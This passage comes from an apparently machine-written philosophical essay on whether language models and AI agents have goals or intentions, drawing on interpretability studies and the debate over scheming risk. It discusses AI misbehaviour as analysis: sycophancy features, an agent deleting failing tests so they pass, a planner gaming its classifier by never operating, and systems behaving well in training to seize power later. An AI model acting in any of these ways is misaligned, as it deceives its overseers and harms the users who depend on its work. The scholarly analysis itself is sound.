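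This is better evidence of something like an intention than the cheese grids are, because the agent represents moves it has not yet made, and these representations affect which moves it makes. But a plan is different from the goal it serves. The agent's goal in every game is to get the boxes onto the targets, so it may not need a separate representation of that goal. Training may have produced a network that builds the right sort of plans without one, just as the chess program brought its queen out early without a stored instruction to do so. If so, the researchers could edit the agent's plans but would find no stored goal to edit.

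### Tasks and rhymes in language models

A language model can take on a new task with each request, so it has more need to represent its current task. If a user types "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a good model will continue with "down". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a small number of a model's components carry a compact pattern of activity that represents the task the examples demonstrate. They called this pattern a function vector. The function vector for opposites also works in new settings. In a case that Williams describes, researchers add it while the model is processing the single word "common", with no examples before it, and the model answers "rare".

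A function vector represents a task, and it meets the standard of use well but the standard of uniformity less well. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) took function vectors for the same concept from prompts in different formats, such as open questions and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so they had almost nothing in common as patterns of activity. The researchers also found "concept vectors", which stay more stable when the format changes.

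The model may still have the same aim when it answers open questions about opposites as when it answers multiple-choice ones. Herrmann and Levinstein say they ask for uniformity partly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects they hadn't tested. They allow that a model might keep track of truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation that functioned as belief. Similarly, a model might aim to give opposites in every format but use a different pattern in each. If one of these patterns were erased, the model might still give opposites just as reliably in the other formats.

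In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Claude might have written most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

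The researchers found that Claude picked the rhyme first. They used another model to break Claude's activity into features, each corresponding to something recognisable, such as a particular word. A feature for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. As Williams recounts on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, this feature helped produce the final word and influenced the words leading up to it. When the feature was less active, the second line was less likely to end with "rabbit".

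This is a plan for the next few words, and it would be hard to explain as a belief. The prompt doesn't mention a rabbit, so the feature can't be recording that it does. The feature could still be a prediction that "rabbit" is coming, but it would be a prediction that helps make itself true, because the feature helps produce the word.

### Traits

Some of what researchers have found inside language models is neither a plan nor a target. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study that identified millions of features in an earlier version of Claude. When the researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Another feature was active when Claude was sycophantic, or flattering its users. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so this feature may correspond to a trait of the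 model rather than an idea it is using. It could also be a goal, if Claude was aiming to flatter, but the study doesn't show that Claude was.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described a way to find and adjust traits such as sycophancy inside a language model. They prompted the model to be sycophantic, prompted it not to be, and took the average difference in its internal activity, which they called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity made its replies more sycophantic. They found similar vectors for malice and for making things up.

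Ryle would have classed these traits as tendencies, like vanity. A persona vector seems to be part of what gives a model such a tendency (the tendency's realiser). Researchers can turn it up or down on its own, at least roughly, so it is fairly discrete. But it needn't represent anything to the model, any more than the chemical that makes someone irritable represents irritation. So researchers can find a separate, adjustable cause of a way of behaving without having found a representation of a goal.

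### Are any of these intentions?

Williams addresses this question in the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?". Drawing heavily on Bratman, he lists five properties that human intentions typically have and checks whether function vectors and the "rabbit" feature have them. He doesn't offer the list as a definition, and he doubts that the question has a simple yes-or-no answer.

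Intentions direct action instead of describing how things are. They can concern the next second or a retirement decades away. They can be as precise as a dancer's steps or as vague as getting a well-paid job. They also involve commitment and planning, as Bratman describes.

Williams thinks both representations direct what the model does, but raises two complications. The first is that a model doesn't produce text while reading a prompt, so a function vector active then may only be describing the task. The second concerns what a representation is for. On one view, a heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping blood is what helped our ancestors survive. A model is trained partly by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote. Representations that arose this way may be for predicting what a writer will do, and may guide the model's own writing only as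 a side effect.

This second worry looks less serious than the first. Most people would say that a man intends to catch a train if his state of mind plays the right part in what he does now, even if human planning evolved from an ability to predict other people. A philosopher who thinks that what a state represents depends on its history would disagree, but could add that later training, which rewards a model for what it writes, may give the same pattern a new function.

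Williams finds fairly good evidence that the representations vary in how abstract they are and how far ahead they extend, though here they extend only over the six words before "rabbit". The evidence for planning is also fairly good. In the poem, a feature for rhyming with "it" seems to activate the features for "rabbit" and other possible rhymes, which resembles moving from an end to the means. The choice of "rabbit" then limits which words can lead up to it, as Bratman would expect of an intention.

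According to Williams, the resemblance to human intentions is weakest in commitment. At the end of the first line, features for other endings, such as "habit", are active along with the one for "rabbit", and they all seem to influence what the model writes. The model then gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated runs might end the second line with "rabbit" sometimes and "habit" at other times. Williams concludes that these features push the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He suspects this may result from how such models work, although he allows that researchers might yet find something inside them that commits the model to one outcome.

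Bratman's ambidextrous player has hitting each target as a goal but intends neither hit. "Rabbit" and "habit" are in much the same position when the model reaches the end of the first line. Each guides what the model does, and at most one can end the next line, so both could be goals of the model in the broad sense before either is an intention.

The random step is less of an obstacle to commitment than Williams suggests. A woman who can't decide between the 8:10 and the 8:25 might toss a coin and be no less committed to the result. Her commitment depends on what happens after the choice. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", very few endings would both rhyme and make sense. Each word it writes stays in the text it is working from, so the words already written help settle the ending, and Williams looks for that settling among the features.

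To test for commitment of Bratman's kind, researchers could intervene halfway through the line by slightly strengthening a rival rhyme and seeing whether the model still writes toward its original one. They could then make the original rhyme unusable, perhaps by forbidding the word, and see whether the model drops it. If the model only had competing tendencies, it would switch as soon as the rival became stronger, whereas a model with something like an intention would keep to the original rhyme until there was a good reason to change.

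These experiments also don't show anything like the woman's intention while she is asleep. Herrmann and Levinstein note that standard models carry no memory from one conversation to the next, and leave open whether beliefs have to be stable over time. Stability is harder to set aside for intentions, because it is central to Bratman's account of them. An AI agent that works for hours can write its plan in a file and consult it, rather like the agent that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed. Someone could delete an entry from the file and see whether the agent stopped working towards that aim.

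An agent's written plan doesn't always match the plan it follows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Chalmers observes that this reasoning could serve as a list of their thoughts, including their goals. But he cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer, and he thinks it probably leaves out important attitudes. So researchers would have to test whether a written plan guides the agent, just as they do with a pattern of activity.

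### The argument that looking inside cannot settle it

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that language models have goals, and that we can tell this from what the models do. They object to using mechanistic interpretability, which explains what AI systems do by their internal mechanisms, to look for mental states. In their view, finding an internal representation this way is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the presence of a mental state.

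To show that someone can follow rules without consulting them at the time, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The module is too slow for conversation, so she speaks by using rough shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping some of the words. In quiet moments, the module checks what the shortcuts produce and corrects them. Cappelen and Dever say that she is following the rules of grammar when she speaks, although someone who examined her brain at that moment would find only shortcuts. They extend this to cases where the corrections come from outside her head, from a linguist or from the habits of her whole community. So a model may still have reasoned even if researchers look inside it for the steps of an argument and don't find them.

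They are right that a failed search doesn't prove much, but the example works less well for goals. Suppose a company trains a machine by correcting it whenever it wastes electricity, until its habits waste very little. We could say that saving electricity is the machine's goal, or that it is the company's goal and the machine merely has thrifty habits. Kenton and colleagues face the same choice when they count the training process as an agent and leave out the program it produces. The case that the goal belongs to the machine gets weaker as more of the correcting happens outside it.

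Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation isn't sufficient, using the example of a method for studying networks that recognise animals. Researchers take one unit of the network and calculate which image would make it most active. If the image looks to them like a dog's snout, they say that the unit detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever reply that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers called a snout. Something about the network has to make the unit represent snouts, and the method doesn't identify it. They add that if an Argentina-shaped group of neurons lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, nobody should conclude that you were thinking about Argentina.

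Chalmers wrote his paper before their book came out, but it contains most of a reply. Most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another rely on information, use or both. In theories based on information, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, and in theories based on use, it represents what it leads the system to deal with. If a unit responds to snouts and makes the network more likely to answer "dog", the network itself connects the unit with snouts, whatever the researchers call the unit. The Argentina-shaped neurons have no such connection with Argentina.

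This reply is incomplete, because a unit that responds to snouts may respond just as strongly to any dark oval surrounded by fur. Researchers can test that by showing the network dark ovals that aren't snouts, but they have to think of the alternative first. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of what makes a state represent something, and he isn't sure that one is possible.

Chalmers also has an answer to the example of the speaker. In 1974 David Lewis asked how one might work out what a man believes and desires, given all the physical facts about him. This is only a thought experiment for a human, but we can know nearly all the facts about how an AI system computes. Chalmers would also count the system's training history and surroundings as evidence. An interpreter who knew how the speaker's shortcuts had been corrected would discover the module's role.

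Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He expects this work to take decades. In his view, the program would not have to store these items separately, because a system can have beliefs and desires without a language of thought and without being built around such states. One can therefore accept his project and still deny that a goal has to be a discrete representation.

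Cappelen and Dever accept that findings about a model's insides might, with further philosophical argument, support conclusions about what it thinks. This matters because behaviour also needs interpreting, as Armstrong and Mindermann's four descriptions of one mouse showed. If a mouse goes to the wrong place, we might use internal evidence to work out whether it has lost track of the cheese or is heading for the corner. Such evidence is weaker when researchers find nothing. Mini and colleagues could tell that their eleven grids were not the whole mechanism only because moving the cheese redirected the mouse better than changing the grids did. They could not have made that comparison for a goal nobody had thought of.

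## Do language models have goals on the main theories of mind?

On most theories, a language model that keeps written plans and memories has goals, at least while it is working on a task. It is less certain whether a chatbot without such plans and memories has goals, mainly because its apparent goals can change with the wording of a question.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build their case on language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores text and feeds relevant parts back to the model. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent started with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program kept a file of what the agent observed and used the language model GPT-3.5 to rate the importance of each memory, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day. The agent could revise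 its plan if something unexpected happened.

One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every other villager, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its planning. For each theory, the table gives a verdict on either this agent or a bare chatbot.

| Theory | What having a goal takes | Verdict | Weakest point |
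|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An inner representation that plays the causal role of a goal | Yes for the party planner, open for a bare chatbot | A stored sentence may have little influence on behaviour |
| Dispositions to act | Being disposed to do what would bring the outcome about if one's beliefs were true | Yes for the party planner, doubtful for a bare chatbot | Small changes in wording can change what the model does |
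| Interpretationism | Behaviour that is best predicted by assuming the goal | Yes within a task, doubtful across conversations | Rival goals may predict the behaviour equally well |
| Dispositions to act, think and feel | The right actions, thoughts and feelings | Borderline at best, unless the system has experiences | Nobody knows how to test for experiences |
| Functionalism based on everyday psychology | A state that does what people ordinarily expect goals to do | Probably yes for the party planner | People may disagree about what to expect |
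| Functionalism based on human psychology | A state that works as goals do in humans | Probably no | It may exclude every non-human mind |
| Selection by learning | Training that selected outputs for their later effects | Depends on the training | Training may have rewarded several outcomes at once |

### What each theory looks for

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents plainly meet Fodor's three conditions for having beliefs and desires. The sentence about the party has content, the program makes it affect what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behavior by considering what it wants. They conclude that language agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

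Researchers could test whether the sentence about the party guided the agent by deleting the sentence and restarting the village. If the agent still organised a party, perhaps because GPT-3.5 tends to produce parties whenever a story reaches February, a representationalist should no longer conclude that the sentence was the agent's goal.

A bare chatbot has no such file, so any representations must be inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. One of their examples is the Othello-playing network, where the probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

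They are much less confident that language models have beliefs and desires. A network could represent parties in great detail without wanting to have one, and a representation that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not play the role of a desire. Still, they think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside the network.

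The first problem for theories based on behaviour is that a bare language model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein have two good replies. One is that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. The other is that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires.

They also cite experiments in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had models play games about sharing money. In one game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT models made more generous offers as proposer, while the newer one did not change its offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments to suggest that models can use game theory. I find this weak evidence, because a model whose behaviour just drifted with the preceding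 text would also change its offers after playing a different role.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer better evidence in the 2026 journal version, which adds a discussion of coding agents. These agents divide a request into smaller jobs, edit many files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. They often write a list of steps and follow it. An agent that finds one software library missing and installs another is doing something similar to what the woman did when her bus didn't come.

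Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless still considered the question open. One reason is that coding agents get their goals from users. But if the woman's employer had told her to take the 8:10, she would still intend to take it. Another is that current agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. This counts against long-lasting goals, but a man with severe amnesia can still intend to make a cup of tea. Language agents with memory files also avoid part of the problem.

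Their third reason is harder to answer. A coding agent's behaviour depends on its original training, later training, the company's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to make all the tests pass, and the quickest way is to delete the failing tests. If trivial changes in the user's wording determined whether the agent deleted them, it would be hard to argue that the agent had been trying to produce working software.

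For an interpretationist, it matters whether a simpler description would predict the agent equally well. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) similarly asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent. He doesn't think being made of mindless parts rules this out, since people are made of mindless cells.

The answer is different on theories that require feelings. On Schwitzgebel's account, a system without experiences could be at most a borderline case of having attitudes, even if it acted and reasoned in all the right ways. Some philosophers hold that desiring something is being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system that cannot feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person might act from duty without any pleasure. They also think we could discover that visitors from another planet had beliefs and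 desires before we knew whether they were conscious. This second example is persuasive evidence of how we would use the words "belief" and "desire", but a follower of Galen Strawson could reply that we would be assuming the visitors were conscious.

Functionalists disagree about whether language agents have mental states. Lewis's approach suggests that they do because, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, their designers built them to work as everyday psychology expects. Other functionalists define mental states by how they work in humans, according to scientific psychology, and may therefore deny that language agents have any. That denial would be harder to defend if researchers found that a model's representations of its current task behaved much like a person's.

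Patrick Butlin's "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022) ties a machine's goals to how it learned, and argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input separately. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its next inputs, and it learns to do well over a whole series of them. A program learning chess this way might come to sacrifice a knight because such sacrifices often lead to checkmate ten moves later.

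Language models usually go through both kinds of training. A model first learns to predict the next word of existing texts, and its predictions have no effect on how those texts continue. Later, people or other models rate its complete replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. By Butlin's test, a model with only the first kind of training has no goals, but one with both may have some. The case is stronger for a coding agent rewarded in training for finishing long tasks, since an early edit can affect whether the tests pass an hour later.

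Butlin's test doesn't identify which goal such a system has. People tend to rate helpful replies highly, so training selects for both being helpful and seeming helpful. The CoinRun agent's rewards were ambiguous in the same way until researchers moved the coin.

### Starting from what ChatGPT obviously does

Cappelen and Dever think that going through the theories is the wrong way to begin. Cappelen and Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, with beliefs, desires and plans. (They take no position on consciousness.) The part of their argument that concerns goals goes like this:

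1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. So ChatGPT has goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat the first premise as a plain observation. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it tells us that the capital is Paris. We know from observations like this that other people have minds, without examining their brains or choosing a theory of mind, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently. They say that an action is strong evidence of an intention, which only strong contrary evidence could outweigh, but they don't claim that the links between the premises are true by definition.

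A description of how something works doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it, so the common sceptical reply that ChatGPT is just predicting the next word doesn't show that it lacks goals. Cappelen and Dever make this point with a hundred-dollar bill, which is made of dyed linen and cotton but also has value.

The problem is the word "answers". A railway website answers questions about when the next train leaves, and Block's enormous table would answer any question at all. If that counts as answering, the second premise is doubtful, because neither the website nor the table seems to act. The first premise, however, is no longer a simple observation if answering requires meaning to answer. Cappelen and Dever could say that what we know about the inner workings of Block's table outweighs the evidence of its answers. That seems right, but then what we learn about the inner workings of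 a language model could matter too.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a small goal. ChatGPT would have the goal of telling someone the capital of France, and would achieve it within seconds. The argument doesn't show that ChatGPT has any aim that lasts from one conversation to the next.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more cautious view, which they call modest inflationism. They think people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the models have them. They say we can understand beliefs and desires in a fairly undemanding way, as Fodor did, whereas consciousness requires much more. If a model meets Fodor's conditions for belief, it has at least "F-belief", a state that may lack the richness of human belief but is still genuinely mental.

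They admit that Fodor's account might be false, and that if "belief" just means whatever meets his conditions, it is trivial that anything meeting them has beliefs. They reply that his conditions pick out a real kind of mental state even if human belief involves more. This reply needs support from cases in which a state that meets only those conditions explains something. Attributing a goal in this minimal sense is useful if it lets us predict what the system will do when its first method fails.

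### One goal, many or none?

The woman gives the same answer whether someone asks her "Are you catching the 8:10?" or "Which train are you getting?" Language models are often less consistent when a question is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this inconsistency as perhaps the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible responses.

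One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent. If a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This is reasonable, but it is useful only if each agent keeps its goal for the rest of its conversation, including when the user rephrases a request. Suppose the model gives different advice when a user replaces "purchase" with "buy". We could say that there are two agents with different goals, one for each word, but this would add nothing to the observation that the advice changed.

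The other response is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the variation. The model may tell different users different things because it says what each wants to hear, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the instability would then be evidence of lying. This could explain why a model praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a rival, but not why its choice between two options would depend on which it read first, since reversing the list doesn't make either option more pleasing.

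In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable preferences behind the variation. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and tried each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>², which measures how much its value fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

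where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the average values differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome Φ(1) = 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted this pattern better. For example, the largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. Random choice would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices among three outcomes are circular. Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

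Consistent choices are not enough to show that a model has a goal. A thermometer ranks rooms consistently by temperature, but it doesn't want any of them to be warm. A model might likewise rank descriptions by how pleasant they sound without being disposed to bring anything about. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models gave the answer that their earlier choices favoured. This is a better test, but the models were still only saying what they would do.

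Other researchers dispute how much such choices reveal. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the values models seemed to express varied widely with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference, since a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot rate two lives as equal.

The order of the options can have a large effect too. In 2023 Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. By changing which answer came first, they could get ChatGPT to rate Vicuna's answer higher on 66 of 80 questions. Mazeika and colleagues tried both orders, which removes some of this bias but also hides it. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and so look indifferent between them. All these models are now old, and newer ones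 may be more consistent.

Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from inconsistent performance. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we may doubt that she understands arithmetic. But some failures have better explanations. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", a problem more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have odd lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

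This defence works better for abilities than for preferences. If a student adds 17 and 25 and gets 42 on Monday and 32 on Tuesday, we know that 32 was the slip. But if a model chooses whichever of *x* and *y* comes first, we can't use a correct answer to work out which choice expressed its real preference. Unless evidence from inside the model favours one choice, it seems best to say that the model has no settled preference between the two.

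Someone can have goals without having settled preferences about many things. The woman might give inconsistent answers about whether she would rather live in Lisbon or Vienna, but she is definite about the 8:10. A coding agent that keeps trying to finish a program through a dozen failed tests has one goal during that task, whatever it says about the value of lives in different countries. It will have a different goal on another day. The evidence that a single goal lies behind everything a model does is much weaker.

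### What would have the goal?

Even if the party planner in Smallville wanted to hold a party, GPT-3.5 probably did not. The same network wrote every villager's plans, and the villagers' descriptions gave them different goals. If one villager wants a party and another wants a quiet evening, it would be strange to say that the network wants both. It is more natural to say that the party planner wants the party, where the planner is the network together with that villager's files and the program that connects them.

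The goal may instead belong to a character. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then use what we know about people to predict what the character will say, without believing that anything has the character's beliefs and goals. In one of their examples, the game of twenty questions, a person who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object. A chatbot that says this is playing the part of someone who has chosen, but it may not have chosen anything. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

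The role-play view explains why a chatbot's statements about itself are often poor evidence. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business. Claude told a customer that it would make deliveries in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Claude had no body and no way to deliver anything, so it had none of the dispositions of someone who intends to make a delivery. Its words fitted the character of a helpful shopkeeper. Models learn from text in which people constantly mention their intentions, so we should expect models to mention intentions whether or not they have any.

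*Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises two objections to treating language models as nothing more than role-players. One is that keeping up an ironic attitude toward some chatbots takes constant effort. A reader of a novel can easily remember that the hero is fictional, but companies design some chatbots to make users forget that they are talking to a fictional character. This practical objection is a reason to worry about the chatbots, but it doesn't show that the role-play view is false.

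The second objection is that a role needs an actor. When an actor plays a furious king, the king's words make sense because the actor really does intend to portray fury. If nothing in a language model has intentions, something else must explain why treating it as a character works so well. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* considers the answer that a model combines patterns from human writing, and compares this with a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only the last few words. Nobody is the author of the resulting story, though it usually makes some sense. The comparison suits early models, whose personality could change from one paragraph to the next, but it suits today's assistants less well because they keep to a stable role while they search the web, examine pictures and operate other software.

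Shanahan and colleagues were cautious about what lies behind the role, and a defender of their view need not accept that playing a role requires an actor with its own intentions. Training on human writing could enable a network to continue the behaviour of someone with a certain goal without giving the network that goal. But playing a part is harder to distinguish from having a goal once the system can act. Someone who plays a pickpocket on stage gives the wallet back afterwards. If he takes wallets from strangers in the street, plans his escape and spends the money, we have no reason to say that only his character is stealing. Likewise, if an agent in the role of a programmer repairs the software and finds another way when its first repair fails, the dispositions to do so belong to the system itself.

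*Three frameworks for AI mentality* favours treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble beliefs and desires to a limited degree. Schwitzgebel could accept this, though he would also ask whether the models have feelings.

One way to find out what has a given goal is to replace parts of the system. Suppose engineers replace the party planner's network with a newer one but keep its files. If it continues inviting people, the goal didn't depend on the old network. If they instead keep the network and erase the files, it will probably stop planning the party. But a tendency to flatter everyone might survive the loss of the files and disappear with the old network, because training put it there. So if flattery is a goal at all, it belongs to the trained network, while the goal of holding the party belongs to the larger system. The two could conflict when a guest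 suggests a bad idea for the party.

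## Does the risk of AI systems pursuing unwanted goals depend on inner goals?

Some AI researchers worry that a future system might behave well in training just so that it can gain power later and use it for aims that nobody gave it. They call this scheming. It sounds like the behaviour of a person with a secret plan, so the worry may seem mistaken if AI systems have no inner goals.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended a view close to this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on the AI Optimists blog. They mainly criticized an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report on scheming. According to this argument, a system with almost any long-term goal could do well in training, because doing well would help it gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to do equally well. So more of the goals that do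 well in training belong to schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which leaves 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> ways to answer the remaining problems. Nearly all of these are badly wrong, yet networks trained like this do get new problems right. Critics answered that training chooses among settings of a network's weights, and that more settings produce a simple rule than produce any particular jumble of answers. Some form of the counting argument may therefore still work, but it has to show which goals are simple for a network to learn.

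### Goals that explain and goals that classify

Someone could also defend the original argument by counting goals instead of behaviours, on the grounds that goals are more fundamental. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only at the most fundamental level of explanation. Belrose and Pope don't accept his rule, but they think it would help their opponents only if goals were fundamental, a view they call goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk about goals is just a way of classifying behaviour. On this view, a trained system has many habits that different situations set off, and people may find it convenient to sum these up by attributing a goal.

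They take their picture of a goal realist's machine from *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of Carlsmith's report. It describes a system with a "goal slot" and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot. The engine includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to work out means to ends. If someone put a new goal in the slot, the engine would immediately start pursuing it. Carlsmith contrasts this clean arrangement with a messy one, in which the system pursues goals through a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate its goals from its beliefs and skills. He thinks it is an open question how far AI systems will resemble the clean arrangement.

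Belrose and Pope's two options leave out most of the positions philosophers hold. Belrose and Pope count both Dennett and Paul Churchland as reductionists, although only Dennett thought that people had beliefs and desires. The temperature of the water explained why the flask cracked, even though it wasn't fundamental, and Ryle thought a man's vanity explained his boasting. Someone can therefore reject the goal slot and still think that a system does things because of its goals.

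In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because an agent's goals can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. The Weather Watchers may be an exception. But even if the claim is true, a schemer and an honest system could have different goals while acting alike throughout training, because they might differ only in what they would do in a situation that has never occurred, such as a chance to seize power.

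### The planner that never operates

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a goal slot, because such a slot is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to learn and keep information that is useless for its present one. It also can't use the shortcuts that specialising in one task would allow. In practice, training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained parts.

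This is a good reason not to expect a clean separation. But companies sell AI agents that are supposed to do whatever task a customer describes, so they have a reason to pay for flexibility. Carlsmith expects pressure in both directions. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts may fail her if she switches to cryptocurrency. A system that has to handle unfamiliar tasks needs some general ability to reason about means, and people have this ability too.

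Even a system that contains an explicit objective may not pursue it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that plans operations. A language model proposes plans, and a classifier trained on past cases estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that the system's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier's scores, so someone who looked inside could be wrong to conclude that its goal was to avoid lawsuits. If the system considers enough plans, it will find one that exploits a weakness in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

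Suppose that one in 10,000 of the language model's proposals is a plan of this kind, and that the classifier always scores such plans lowest. If the system considers *N* proposals, the chance that it chooses never to operate is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Plans considered | Chance that the system chooses never to operate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

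The classifier is the same in every row, but the system goes from planning ordinary operations to planning none. So researchers can find a quantity that a system minimises without finding its goal. Belrose and Pope add that such a planner wouldn't scheme. It wouldn't propose blackmailing the administrators into cancelling surgery, because a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans wouldn't rate a plan as safer for mentioning blackmail.

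They are probably right about this planner, but a hospital that followed its advice would let patients die while the staff mopped the floor. The planner would be dangerous even without a goal as definite as avoiding lawsuits. It is also unusually limited, since it scores descriptions of plans and gets no feedback on what happens when someone carries them out. A system that acts, observes the results and tries again can discover ways to get what it is after that no classifier of written plans would suggest.

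### What the frog snaps at

Belrose and Pope think goal realism led Fodor into a mistake about evolution. Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are quite often flies. A frog that aimed at flies and one that aimed at black dots would catch the same number of flies, so natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. Fodor insisted that there must be a fact about which the frog is aiming at, and concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

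Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that frogs have no inner aims that precise. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to encounter. In their view, such frogs are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice, and the same is true of AI systems that training has shaped to behave well.

Even if nothing in the frog means "fly" as opposed to "black dot", we can still ask whether it will snap at a black pellet that a biologist flicks past it. Researchers ran a similar test on the agent trained on CoinRun by moving the coin, and the agent often ran past it. Belrose and Pope's reply is therefore less reassuring if an AI system will meet situations that differ in important ways from its training. They think we can usually predict a system's goals from the behaviour that its training data illustrate.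 But they admit that the data may illustrate conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which of these will have more influence in unfamiliar situations, which is what anyone worried about scheming will want to know.

### Stubborn pursuit without a slot

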